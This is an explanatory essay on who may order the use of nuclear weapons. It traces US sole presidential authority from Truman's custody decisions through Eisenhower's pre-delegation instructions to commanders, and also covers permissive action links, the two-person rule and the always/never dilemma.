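# Who can order the use of nuclear weapons: central release authority, pre-delegation and permissive action links

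## Authority, possession and the ability to fire

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and equipment through which a state looks after its nuclear weapons in peacetime and would order their use in war. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of them keep the details of their command systems secret, but Slocombe's *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006) says that wherever outsiders know anything about the rules, only the most senior political leaders can authorise use. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* adds that in practically every nuclear-armed state the power appears to rest with a single person. In the United States this is called sole authority, meaning that the president may order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Knight-Boyle's *All the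 King’s Weapons* explains that sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, and that its usual legal justification is the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

A rule about who may order the use of a nuclear weapon does not determine who holds the weapon or who could detonate it. The phrase "finger on the button" confuses these three things. Release authority is the right to order the weapon's use. Custody is physical possession and guarding of the weapon. The official American definition, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), is responsibility for controlling the weapon, moving it and deciding who gets near it. The ability to fire is the practical ability to produce a nuclear explosion with what is at hand.

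### A pilot in an armed aircraft

In late 1960 members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear storage sites in Western Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior staff member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled that German fighter-bombers at one airbase were loaded with nuclear weapons and that the German pilots had virtual control over them, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. Years afterwards he told a conference a more vivid but vaguer version, which is retold in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*. In that version, the aircraft may have been German or Turkish, the weapons were fully operational, a foreign pilot sat in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

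That pilot had no release authority, but was sitting in a jet loaded with the bomb and could have taken off and dropped it. The United States formally kept custody through the sentry, a teenager, but in practice that custody lasted only as long as the sentry was willing and able to stop the jet.

Governments can change this situation in several ways. If guards keep the bomb in a bunker until the order comes, the pilot loses both possession and the ability to fire. If technicians leave the bomb on the aircraft but fit it with a coded lock (a permissive action link, or PAL), the pilot keeps possession but loses the ability to fire. If the president tells commanders in advance that they may attack should Washington be destroyed (pre-delegation), authority passes down to them without any change to the hardware.

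NATO's later written rules for such aircraft separated custody from release. Under the procedure in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), NATO commanders send mission authority to the allied squadron, and American commanders separately send transfer and release authority to the American unit that guards the bombs. The guards hand over a weapon only when a valid order has come through both channels, and they keep custody until an order authorises release.

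Other people in the system hold different combinations of authority, possession and the ability to fire. An American president has release authority but has no weapon to hand and cannot launch one personally. Crews of American land-based missiles work beside their weapons but need a launch code from outside before they can fire, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The crew of a British missile submarine has everything a launch requires except the authority to fire. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, draws this distinction between the ability to use nuclear weapons and the authority to do so.

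### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls it a dilemma, because measures that serve one half can weaken the other. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a Senate committee that giving lower commanders the power to fire may defeat an enemy's plan for a first strike, but also raises the chance that somebody fires without authority or in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, describes a similar trade-off in how states store their weapons. Fully assembled weapons can be used quickly but have fewer barriers against misuse. Keeping them in pieces adds barriers, but the state then needs time to put them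 together, and an enemy may destroy them first.

The conflict between always and never isn't total. Feaver credits earlier leaders with improvements that did not make the dilemma worse, and better communications are a likely example. But Feaver doubts that anyone can solve the problem permanently, because the right balance changes with technology and the adversary. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe a trilemma by adding a third requirement, civilian control that is stricter than for any conventional weapon. A general who retaliates with advance permission can satisfy the always/never rule even though a soldier, rather than a civilian, makes the decision to fire.

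Read broadly, the problem covers four different failures.

**Accidental detonation** means that a weapon goes off unintentionally because of a crash, fire, fault or handling error. Preventing it is mostly an engineering task. According to the Department of Defense, American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each accident. In a stockpile of 4,000 weapons that only just met the lifetime limit, the chance of at least one such detonation in normal service would be about four in a million. Designers enclose the critical parts in a barrier with electrical gates ("stronglinks"). Each gate opens only to a particular pattern of pulses that lightning or static is very unlikely to reproduce. One of those patterns must not be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter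 it. The weapon also has "weaklinks", parts that it needs in order to fire and that break early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before the barrier fails.

**Unauthorised use** is the deliberate use of a nuclear weapon by someone without the right to order it. Arceneaux describes two ways this could happen. A commander may decide to bypass the chain of command, or may fire without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position and capture the weapons. The second case is harder to screen for because the officer need not be disloyal or mad. Either could take a country across the nuclear threshold, the line between conventional and nuclear war, and Feaver warns that a single detonation might set off an escalation nobody could stop.

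**A valid order based on false information** fits the always/never formula badly. An analyst writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, uses "inadvertence" for the danger that a false alarm prompts forces on ready alert to launch. False alarms have happened, and both the United States and Russia have forces they could launch before an incoming attack lands. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and the crews obeyed, the system would technically have succeeded under the formula, because the order was authentic and the weapons worked. The Department of Defense's four safety and control standards have the same gap. They cover accidents, inadvertent launch, unauthorised access and deliberate launch without orders, but none concerns whether the person giving the order has the facts right.

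**Failure to carry out a valid order** can happen because the leaders are dead or cut off (decapitation), because the weapons are gone, or because people down the line do not act. Feaver asks whether the "button pushers" would fire, given what is now known about nuclear war, and whether officers trained to refuse illegal orders would recognise a nuclear order as legal. Nobody can answer these questions from experience. A crew's refusal would defeat deterrence if the attack were real, but would save millions of lives if the alarm were false.

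### What each tool does

States rely on a handful of tools, and each helps with some of these failures while leaving others alone or making them worse.

| Tool | Accidental detonation | Unauthorised use | Valid order on false information | Valid order not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | No effect | Helps: crews act only on messages they can verify | No effect: crews verify the sender, not the reason | Helps, if the message arrives |
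| Custody (guards, separate storage) | Some help | Helps: keeps weapons from people with no right to them | Little effect, beyond delay | Hurts: handing weapons over takes time |
| Two-person rule | Some help: a second person can catch mistakes | Helps: stops a lone actor | No effect where one leader decides | Can hurt: one absence or refusal may block a step |
| Coded locks | Little effect | Helps: stops or delays anyone without the code | No effect | Hurts, if the code does not arrive |
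| Warning systems | No effect | No effect | Helps when right, causes the failure when wrong | Helps: leaders may have time to act before warheads land |

No measure in the table helps in every column, and several serve the same purpose. The U.S. Air Force groups coded locks, reliability checks on personnel and the two-person concept together as measures against accidental or unauthorised use, which is the "never" half. The measures do least to prevent an order given in error, since only warning systems address it directly, and they may also cause the error.

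The two-person rule requires that no one person can carry out a critical step alone. In American practice, at least two screened and certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and the Department of Defense requires each of them to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden. The department also bars from these teams anyone with access to a category of secrets about how a person might bypass a weapon's protections.

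Launch crews work under the same principle. PBS News Hour reported that no American officer in charge of nuclear missiles, aircraft or submarines can launch alone. The president, however, has sole authority to order a launch, so no second person has to agree to the order.

None of these tools is guaranteed to work. The Department of Defense's glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. Feaver argues that hardware such as locks matters less than software, meaning the rules about who holds the codes, and that both matter less than "wetware", the people who follow the rules or don't. Feaver also describes a "paradox of control", in which tightening restrictions to the point where subordinates cannot do their jobs gives them a stronger incentive to find workarounds, which their leaders may never hear about. That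 seems a serious problem for any proposal that only adds another lock.

One could try to avoid this problem by removing people from the launch process. Engineers have been able to build a fully automatic launch system for decades, but in Feaver's account every generation of strategic leaders has judged the idea foolhardy, because people can catch errors as well as make them. The alternative is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that the weapon cannot be used unless a person takes positive action.

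### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver also supplied the standard vocabulary for whole systems in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) and his article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, published in *International Security* the following winter. The article's framework was deductive because reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce.

Under assertive control, political leaders keep a close hold on decisions about use and extensive physical control of the arsenal. Under delegative control, the officers who hold the weapons also have autonomy to decide on their use. According to Arceneaux, assertive control guards against accidents and unauthorised use but leaves forces slower and at risk of being destroyed or cut off by an enemy. Delegative control makes forces ready by removing steps between an officer and a launch. Narang contrasts the two by what happens when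 forces lose contact with the central leadership. An assertive force fails safe, meaning the weapons stay unused, while a delegative force fails deadly, because whoever holds the weapons can still fire them.

Narang and Arceneaux both think the terms "delegative" and "assertive" are useful but too static. Soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so every state must at some point give them the ability to fire. Arceneaux therefore classifies states by when they do this, keeping "delegative" for those that do it in peacetime and "assertive" for those that wait until late in a crisis, and adding "conditional" for those that do it early in a crisis. Narang tentatively suggests that Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight control in peacetime and would loosen that control soon after a conflict began, whereas China would wait as long as possible, perhaps until after it had been hit by a nuclear strike.

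The distinction between authority and the ability to fire matters most for the United States. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, but Narang counts the United States during the Cold War among the few states that delegated in peacetime, partly because submarine crews could have launched even after losing contact with the national leadership. A single label for the whole system, such as "assertive control", hides this difference.

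### Where the positions part

Defenders of sole authority want one elected civilian to decide, which keeps the choice out of military hands. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also recognises this advantage. Supporters of pre-delegation argue that commanders need permission in advance because otherwise no one could order retaliation if the president were killed. Advocates of coded locks want to prevent the people who hold the weapons from firing them without a code, so that control does not depend on trust alone. A fourth group would arrange for retaliation to follow the leader's death, so that an attacker gains nothing by killing the leader. Critics of one-person control object that so much effort goes into restraining subordinates while the leader's decision, the most dangerous one, has no check on it.

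Some of the disagreement is factual. If an enemy could disarm a country by killing a few people in its capital, central control may invite the attack it is supposed to survive, and the case for delegation gets much stronger. That case also depends on whether officers keep to the limits on their delegated authority or pass it further down and read its conditions loosely. It is harder to settle with evidence whether the greater danger is a commander who fires without authority or a leader who has the authority to order a strike but is wrong to use it.

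## The case for leaving the decision to the leader alone

Harry Truman, the first president to have nuclear weapons, thought the greater danger was an officer who fired too readily. The American rule that only the president can order their use grew out of that belief more than any theory of government. In 1962 President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to hold the decision. "History had given him this power," Kennedy said, in a record that Knight-Boyle quotes. The case for sole authority is easiest to follow through that history, because the United States had no such rule when it first used the bomb.

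### The strike order and Marshall's note

On 22 July 1945 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked his deputy in Washington, General Thomas Handy, for a draft order to use the atomic bomb. Marshall was with Truman at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote the draft. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it without changes, and Handy sent it to General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces.

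The War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) ordered his crews to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more on the same list of cities as soon as the project staff had them ready. Nobody had to ask Washington again before each later bomb.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Truman's decision. On the Department of Energy's history pages, its historians treat it as obvious that Truman gave the ultimate authorisation. Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology, finds that hard to document. In an interview with Thomas (2026), published as *Q&A*, he said he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the final order. Truman agreed informally to plans already under way and never approved the order in writing, according to *Presidential unilateral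 nuclear use authority under Truman*, a primer on The President and the Bomb, a website about launch authority. Groves later called Truman's part "noninterference".

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and argues that Truman took control of the bomb because he had misunderstood it. The argument centers on Kyoto, which Stimson wanted off the target list. Truman agreed, then wrote in a private journal that the target would be "a purely military one", with soldiers and sailors as the target rather than women and children. Wellerstein, who has published the entry among the documents for the book, takes it as sincere. On this reading, Truman believed he had chosen a military base over a city. According to Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, he found out otherwise on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under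 way.

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied by hand on the memo: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President" (George C. Marshall Foundation, *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President*, 2023). The same day Truman told the cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, connects the two records, arguing that Truman was now ending the open-ended authority given by the July order.

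There are other explanations for the pause. Japan had offered to surrender in the early hours of 10 August, which gave Truman an ordinary diplomatic reason to hold back. Groves also claimed some of the credit. According to his own records, as retold by the George C. Marshall Foundation, he recommended delaying the third bomb's shipment and on 13 August held it back without instructions because he couldn't reach Stimson or Marshall. Wellerstein doesn't accept this, because documents from those days show Groves doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

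The claim about Truman's motive rests mainly on one diary and a charitable reading of one journal entry. I think it is the more likely account, but the rule changed whatever his motive was. Before Marshall's note, the air force could drop the next bomb without asking anyone, and afterwards it needed the president's approval.

### Custody as a means of control

Marshall's note applied to one bomb in one war. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the whole programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians appointed by the president. The act let the president order the commission to give bombs to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required.

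Lawyers and officials have often cited that clause as the statutory basis for presidential launch authority. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the clause covers only who holds the weapons, and that the act contains nothing about their use. In practice the difference hardly mattered at first. Bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off, and the military couldn't use bombs it didn't have, whatever its orders. Civilian custody was the only physical barrier Truman had.

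The armed forces pressed for custody of the bombs from the start, and pressed harder in 1948, after a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin. On 15 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, raised the matter with Truman. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman intended to keep the decision in his own hands and did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

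Forrestal brought a formal request to the White House on 21 July, with the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Wellerstein (2025) sets out the four arguments:

- Splitting control between two agencies risked "mistake, confusion, and failure to act" if the enemy launched a massive surprise attack.
- Troops who would have to use the weapon in an emergency needed to inspect and handle it beforehand.
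- The military could spread the bombs among several sites, ready for prompt delivery once the president approved their use.
- Military experience with the bombs would help the people designing new ones.

These arguments had some merit, and the one about confusion has remained relevant since the dispute ended. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that only the commission had the expertise to handle the bombs safely. The minutes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), record his main objection, which was that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because its use would have the widest diplomatic consequences.

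The military side then damaged its own case. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that improve when salesmen hear customers complain. Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," and added that it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, protested that spending 98 per cent of atomic money on weapons made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. By Wellerstein's account, Truman already distrusted the officers' eagerness, and nothing he heard at the meeting would have reassured him.

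Truman turned the request down two days later. In a public statement on 24 July, he gave as his reason that a free society places civil authority above military power, so custody of atomic weapons belongs with civilians (Truman Library, 1948). He later transferred a few bombs to the military, but never more than nine complete weapons and none before 1951. Later presidents transferred nearly the entire stockpile.

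Truman's refusal to give the military custody of atomic bombs carried little risk in 1948, though it would have been much riskier ten years later. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949, and the head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, estimated that getting a single one into the air could take up to five days. With preparations that slow, a slow handover from civilian guards made little difference.

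### A policy that settled who and left the rest open

Nearly three years after Hiroshima, the United States still had no written rule on who could order an atomic attack. In a 1946 outline of plans for the future bomber force, General Hoyt Vandenberg expected such orders to come from "a very high level — probably by the President". In May 1948 Royall asked for a decision. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative, or that the government might reserve the choice to the president or some other official. He wanted the answer to be perfectly clear so that nobody would lose time after a sudden attack. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

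The present policy began with one sentence in NSC-30, a paper that the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, adopted on 16 September 1948. Under that sentence, the Chief Executive would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war "when he considers such decision to be required".

The council spent most of the paper arguing against deciding anything else in advance. It argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, so it would be unwise to require or forbid the bomb's use beforehand ("a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster"). In a public debate, Americans would face a moral question before they could see what was at stake. Soviet leaders must also never have the slightest reason to think that the United States might not use the bomb, because even a doubt could provoke them. The council therefore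 declined to say whether, when or in what circumstances the country would use it.

Truman wanted the decision to rest with someone who would refuse the generals, while the council wanted Moscow to believe that someone would authorize the weapons' use, and wanted no rule that might restrict that person. Giving one decision-maker full discretion met both aims, which may be why the policy was adopted so easily. Truman himself accepted both aims. At a meeting with military leaders a few days later, he said that he prayed he would never have to make the decision but would make it if he had to.

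### From preventing use to responding fast

Truman's version of sole authority restrained nuclear use, in part by deliberately delaying it. The usual argument for sole authority today is almost the opposite, that it enables nuclear use as quickly as possible when necessary, according to Knight-Boyle, who dates the first signs of the change to the Korean War, which began in 1950.

The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) set out how a president should get advice on using atomic weapons. Any proposal to use them would start with, or go first to, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who would give their military reasons. The president would then meet the Joint Chiefs together with the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and would talk to leaders of Congress if there was time. The study stated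 a preference for Congress to declare war first.

The drafters made an exception for a surprise attack on the United States. In that case the country would have to launch "an immediate atomic counter-attack". The president would act under the constitutional powers of the commander-in-chief and consult Congress as soon as possible. They thought this less likely and expected most decisions to follow a period of rising tension, with time for advice.

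Over the following years planners built the system around the exception. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command had assumed 40 to 45 days to go to war, and by 1957 it needed two hours. Missiles that crews could fire within minutes came next. Once a Soviet attack could destroy American forces on the ground, a president who took a day to consult might have nothing left to order. One person can decide faster than a committee, so the rule that Truman had used to slow things down became a way of speeding them up. (President Eisenhower worried that even one person might be too slow and gave some commanders instructions in advance.)

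The two rationales need different evidence. Truman chose not to use nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis or the Korean War, which supports the case for civilian control as a brake. It doesn't show whether one person can make a sound decision in a few minutes, because Truman never had to decide that quickly.

### Why allies got consultation but no veto

Presidents also had to decide whether to share the decision with foreign governments. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, so the decision to bomb Japan was formally a joint one. In January 1948, a new arrangement between the two governments and Canada cancelled those promises.

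Britain soon wanted a say again in whether the United States used the bomb. In 1950 American bombers and atomic bomb casings began arriving at British bases, and in late November Truman told reporters that the government was actively considering using the bomb in Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington and asked for a commitment to consult. Truman agreed in conversation. The University of Toronto's *13 December 1950*, a note on a declassified Canadian file, reports that on the last day Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Attlee that the final communiqué should contain no such commitment. The published text recorded only Truman's "desire" to keep Attlee informed. According to a State Department record, when a British diplomat later raised the matter, an American official answered that the communiqué was the American position, "no more and no less".

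State Department planners wrote in a paper of April 1951 that the whole government agreed commitments to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority to order the use of atomic weapons. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use*, traces the dispute with Britain through to 1954 and finds that British governments pressed for a formal agreement throughout, while the Americans remained determined to decide alone.

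Truman did give the British a private, personal assurance that he would not decide to use nuclear weapons without consulting them, but it lapsed when he left office. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, then had to ask whether Eisenhower would repeat it. Eden wanted no publicity for the assurance, according to a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published.

Britain had more say over the use of bases on its own territory. A communiqué of January 1952 made their use in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time. Knight-Boyle reads the reference to circumstances as an escape clause, and it probably was one. But a few months later the National Security Council's staff wrote of governments "whose consent is required" before American forces could launch atomic strikes from bases in their countries. An ally could hope to control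 strikes launched from its own territory, but not those the president ordered from elsewhere.

Two later agreements followed the same model. In 1958, after new American weapons had arrived in Britain and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the diplomats Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean wrote procedures for reaching a joint decision. The procedures made consultation depend on the circumstances, though each side would take "every possible step" to consult the other first. According to NATO's own history, the allies met in Athens in 1962 to discuss how far to share control of nuclear forces. Under the resulting guidelines, the United States and Britain said they intended to consult the alliance "if time permits".

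The non-nuclear allies feared that Washington might use the weapons without asking them, but they also feared that it might not use them at all. This second fear helps explain why they accepted so little. Harold Watkinson, the British defence minister, told Parliament that the Athens decisions would give those allies greater assurance that the weapons on which their defence depended "will be available" (Hansard, 1962). That assurance would be much weaker if every ally had a veto.

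### How an order would reach the crews

The present procedure starts years before any crisis. Each new president either keeps the existing written guidance on nuclear war or issues new guidance. General C. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, paraphrased such guidance to Knight-Boyle as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The Defense Department and military planners turn this guidance into targets and then into strike options, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. Planners keep the options up to date, for instance by removing a missile silo that Russia has dismantled. A military aide who stays near the president at all times carries a summary of the options in a briefcase.

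The president doesn't have to choose from this list. Strategic Command can draw up a new option during a crisis, but its lawyers and others in the Pentagon have to review it, so only a small one would be ready quickly. A new plan involving hundreds of weapons would take too long.

If another country launched missiles, satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once. Ground radars could confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. The military wants both kinds of evidence because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Officers at Strategic Command and at the joint American-Canadian warning centre in Colorado would judge how confident they were in the warning and gradually bring more senior people into an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack,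 they would probably call the president immediately.

Advisers on the call would describe the attack and the options. If the president wanted to discuss a nuclear strike, the Pentagon's command centre would turn the call into a formal decision conference. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president could choose to wait for the missiles to land. Some advisers might be impossible to reach, and the president could ignore the others.

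To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card. The code only proves to the command centre that the speaker is the president. The centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

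Crews compare the authentication codes in the message with codes from their own safes. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles could launch in as little as two minutes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if two of the five crews turn their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. This arrangement guards well against a lone rogue crew and against enemy attacks on the launch centres, but it is a poor check on the president because crews can verify only that an order is genuine.

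### What is law and what is custom

In November 1950, after the remarks that alarmed Attlee, the White House announced that "by law, only the President" could authorise the use of the bomb, although no such law existed. *The President and the Bomb* suggests that officials were stretching the custody clause of the 1946 act to give the arrangement a firmer basis. The 1952 staff study repeated the mistake, although its drafters relied on the Constitution when they discussed a surprise attack. The argument now usually made, that the president has this authority as commander-in-chief, came after the policy.

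The rule that the president decides therefore rests on directives and long practice, from NSC-30 to a 2024 Defense Department report to Congress that reaffirmed it. Nearly all the related procedures and limits rest on the same basis. No law requires the president to hold the emergency conference, listen to the secretary of defence or get anyone's agreement. The government's statement that it would consider nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", when vital American or allied interests were at stake, is also just a policy.

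The law limits what a leader can order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not do harm out of proportion to its military value. The military code obliges officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An officer who disobeys a lawful order, wrongly judging it unlawful, risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in war.

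A president's authority to start a nuclear war is much less clear when nobody has attacked and Congress has not declared war. The 1952 drafters thought a declaration of war would clearly authorise the use of atomic weapons, and they expected to get one if time allowed. Knight-Boyle finds considerable legal ambiguity on the point today.

### The commanders' defence

Former commanders such as Kehler defend sole authority because it provides a single clear chain of command with an accountable civilian at the top. Nobody has to work out during an attack which of two officials to obey.

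The argument about clarity is that officers in an underground launch centre can't judge the situation for themselves, so they need one source of orders that they can recognise. If the president and the secretary of defence could each send valid orders, and these conflicted, the crews would have no basis for choosing between them. They might do nothing, or some might fire and others not. An enemy who expected that might doubt that retaliation would come. Royall wanted the same clarity in 1948 when he asked who was in charge.

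Truman's argument was about accountability. Voters choose the president and can remove the president at the next election, but they have no such power over a general. This argument is weaker for a decision that might prevent there being a next election, but civilians may also be more cautious than generals. In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of presidents' dealings with the nuclear command system, Kos finds that most presidents were horrified by the war plans they inherited and tried to avoid nuclear use, though many also made nuclear threats. They consulted advisers but did not always take their advice.

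That evidence supports the defence, but it comes from a few people, none of whom faced an actual nuclear attack. It also doesn't show how much the results depended on who was in office. *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan, 2026) reports that Wellerstein thinks the United States might have used nuclear weapons in Korea under a different leader. If so, sole authority worked in Korea because Truman held it, and a president more willing to use nuclear weapons would have had the same freedom.

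Kehler argues that the people who receive a rash president's order would speak up. If the president called without any crisis to explain it, officers at the command centre would have time to ask what was happening and to bring in others. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that their duty would be to "not say 'no,' but to say, 'we need more information.'" If the order turned out to be illegal, they would have to refuse it. Kehler couldn't imagine them answering "You got it, boss" instead, but allowed that it was theoretically possible.

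This answer weakens the argument from speed, because if there is time to question a president who wants to strike first, speed can't be the reason for letting that president decide alone. That leaves the argument from clarity for such cases. It is a strong argument against giving two people separate power to order a strike, but a much weaker one against requiring a second official to agree, since crews could recognise an order with two authentications about as easily as an order with one.

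## The case for advance authority: Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

The arguments from clarity and speed hold only if the president is alive and the forces can receive the order. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953 to 1961, didn't think the country could count on either in the first hour of a Soviet attack. From 1956 he authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and he spent more than three years debating the conditions with his officials. The next two presidents kept the arrangement in force. Very few people knew about it, and in 1964 President Johnson publicly denied that it existed.

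### A commander with bombers on the radar

At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked the members to imagine a field commander whose radar showed "a flock of enemy bombers" about to attack, and suggested that such an officer would use every weapon within reach. Knight-Boyle, who quotes the minutes, explains that this was a practical concern because the United States had no efficient way to send the president's nuclear orders to the forces and had almost no early warning. A commander who stopped to ask permission could lose the weapons and the troops before getting an answer.

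In asking his question, Eisenhower seems to have assumed that an officer under attack would fire whatever weapons he had. Commanders abroad had more and more nuclear weapons because his government was moving them out of civilian custody, and they could fire them with or without permission. On that view, the president could only choose whether officers would act under written conditions or under none. But a disciplined officer under a flat ban might have waited, and nobody can say how many would have.

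Eisenhower also saw the risk of giving officers this authority. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he recalled during a discussion of custody that civilian control had been meant to keep "some military man" from starting a war with these weapons. Truman had the same worry about a dashing lieutenant colonel. Eisenhower therefore gave the authority only to a small number of very senior officers and wrote down what they could do.

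### From one added sentence to a general authorisation

In March 1956 Eisenhower approved NSC 5602/1, the government's basic statement of national security policy. One paragraph provided that the United States would use nuclear weapons in general war and in smaller operations "as authorized by the President". After a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the subject, Eisenhower approved an extra sentence: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." *The President and the Bomb*, which reproduces the text, treats the sentence as a hint at pre-delegation. The addition formally left the president's sole authority intact, since he would still authorise nuclear use, only earlier. Another paragraph called for consulting allies before a decision, but only if time allowed and nobody was attacking the United States or its forces.

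The first advance authorisation followed a month later and covered only air defence. It let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its territories, and in coastal zones where the military identified incoming planes. The detailed procedures came that December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

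Permission to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers was the easiest to justify. Commanders would have no time to telephone for approval once the bombers neared the coast, and a warhead that exploded among them would not hit the Soviet Union, so even a mistaken shot need not start a war. Eisenhower believed that the decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces, and the later instructions reflect the same idea.

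By early 1957 officials were drafting a much wider authorization. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a version from that February. ("Expend" was the official word for using a nuclear weapon.) The draft would have let a commander use nuclear weapons in response to hostile attack almost anywhere, if the president could not be reached or there was no time to ask. But it excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor forces, limited the number and size of weapons to what the military targets required, and obliged the commander to report to the president immediately afterwards.

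Eisenhower approved the general authorisation on 22 May 1957. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a September 1958 analysis by James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, describes what it added. Commanders could now use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack by sea as well as by air, to defend American forces in foreign countries and international waters against Soviet or Chinese attack, and to retaliate for a nuclear strike on the continental United States.

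Before any of the new permissions could take effect, the Defense Department had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve the result, a process that took until 1959.

### Eisenhower edits the draft

On 27 June 1958 senior officials from both departments met Eisenhower to settle two disputes. The State Department had pointed out the great political advantage of the president keeping control of nuclear use, though John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, didn't press the point. He cared more about the countries that hosted American forces. According to William Burr's summary of the meeting record in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American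 use of the weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them.

Eisenhower was uneasy about the draft for a different reason. He said that giving the authority to a "local commander" "would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that the need to respond quickly might require more delegation.

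Eisenhower settled the dispute about allies by ordering commanders to respect any agreement with the country they were in. He also ordered the State Department to review those agreements and try to revise any that got in the way of American forces defending themselves. Lay noticed that the next draft weakened the allies' position further. It no longer required the consent of the country whose territory was involved, only compliance with any applicable agreements, so a commander would not need the host country's consent where an agreement gave it no say.

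Lay had other doubts about that draft, which reached Eisenhower in August:

- The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, yet it gave as an example a single submarine trying to slip submerged into a major American port.
- Commanders could assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country.
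- In defending themselves, commanders could strike all parts of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay warned that with long-range weapons such a defence could amount to retaliation.

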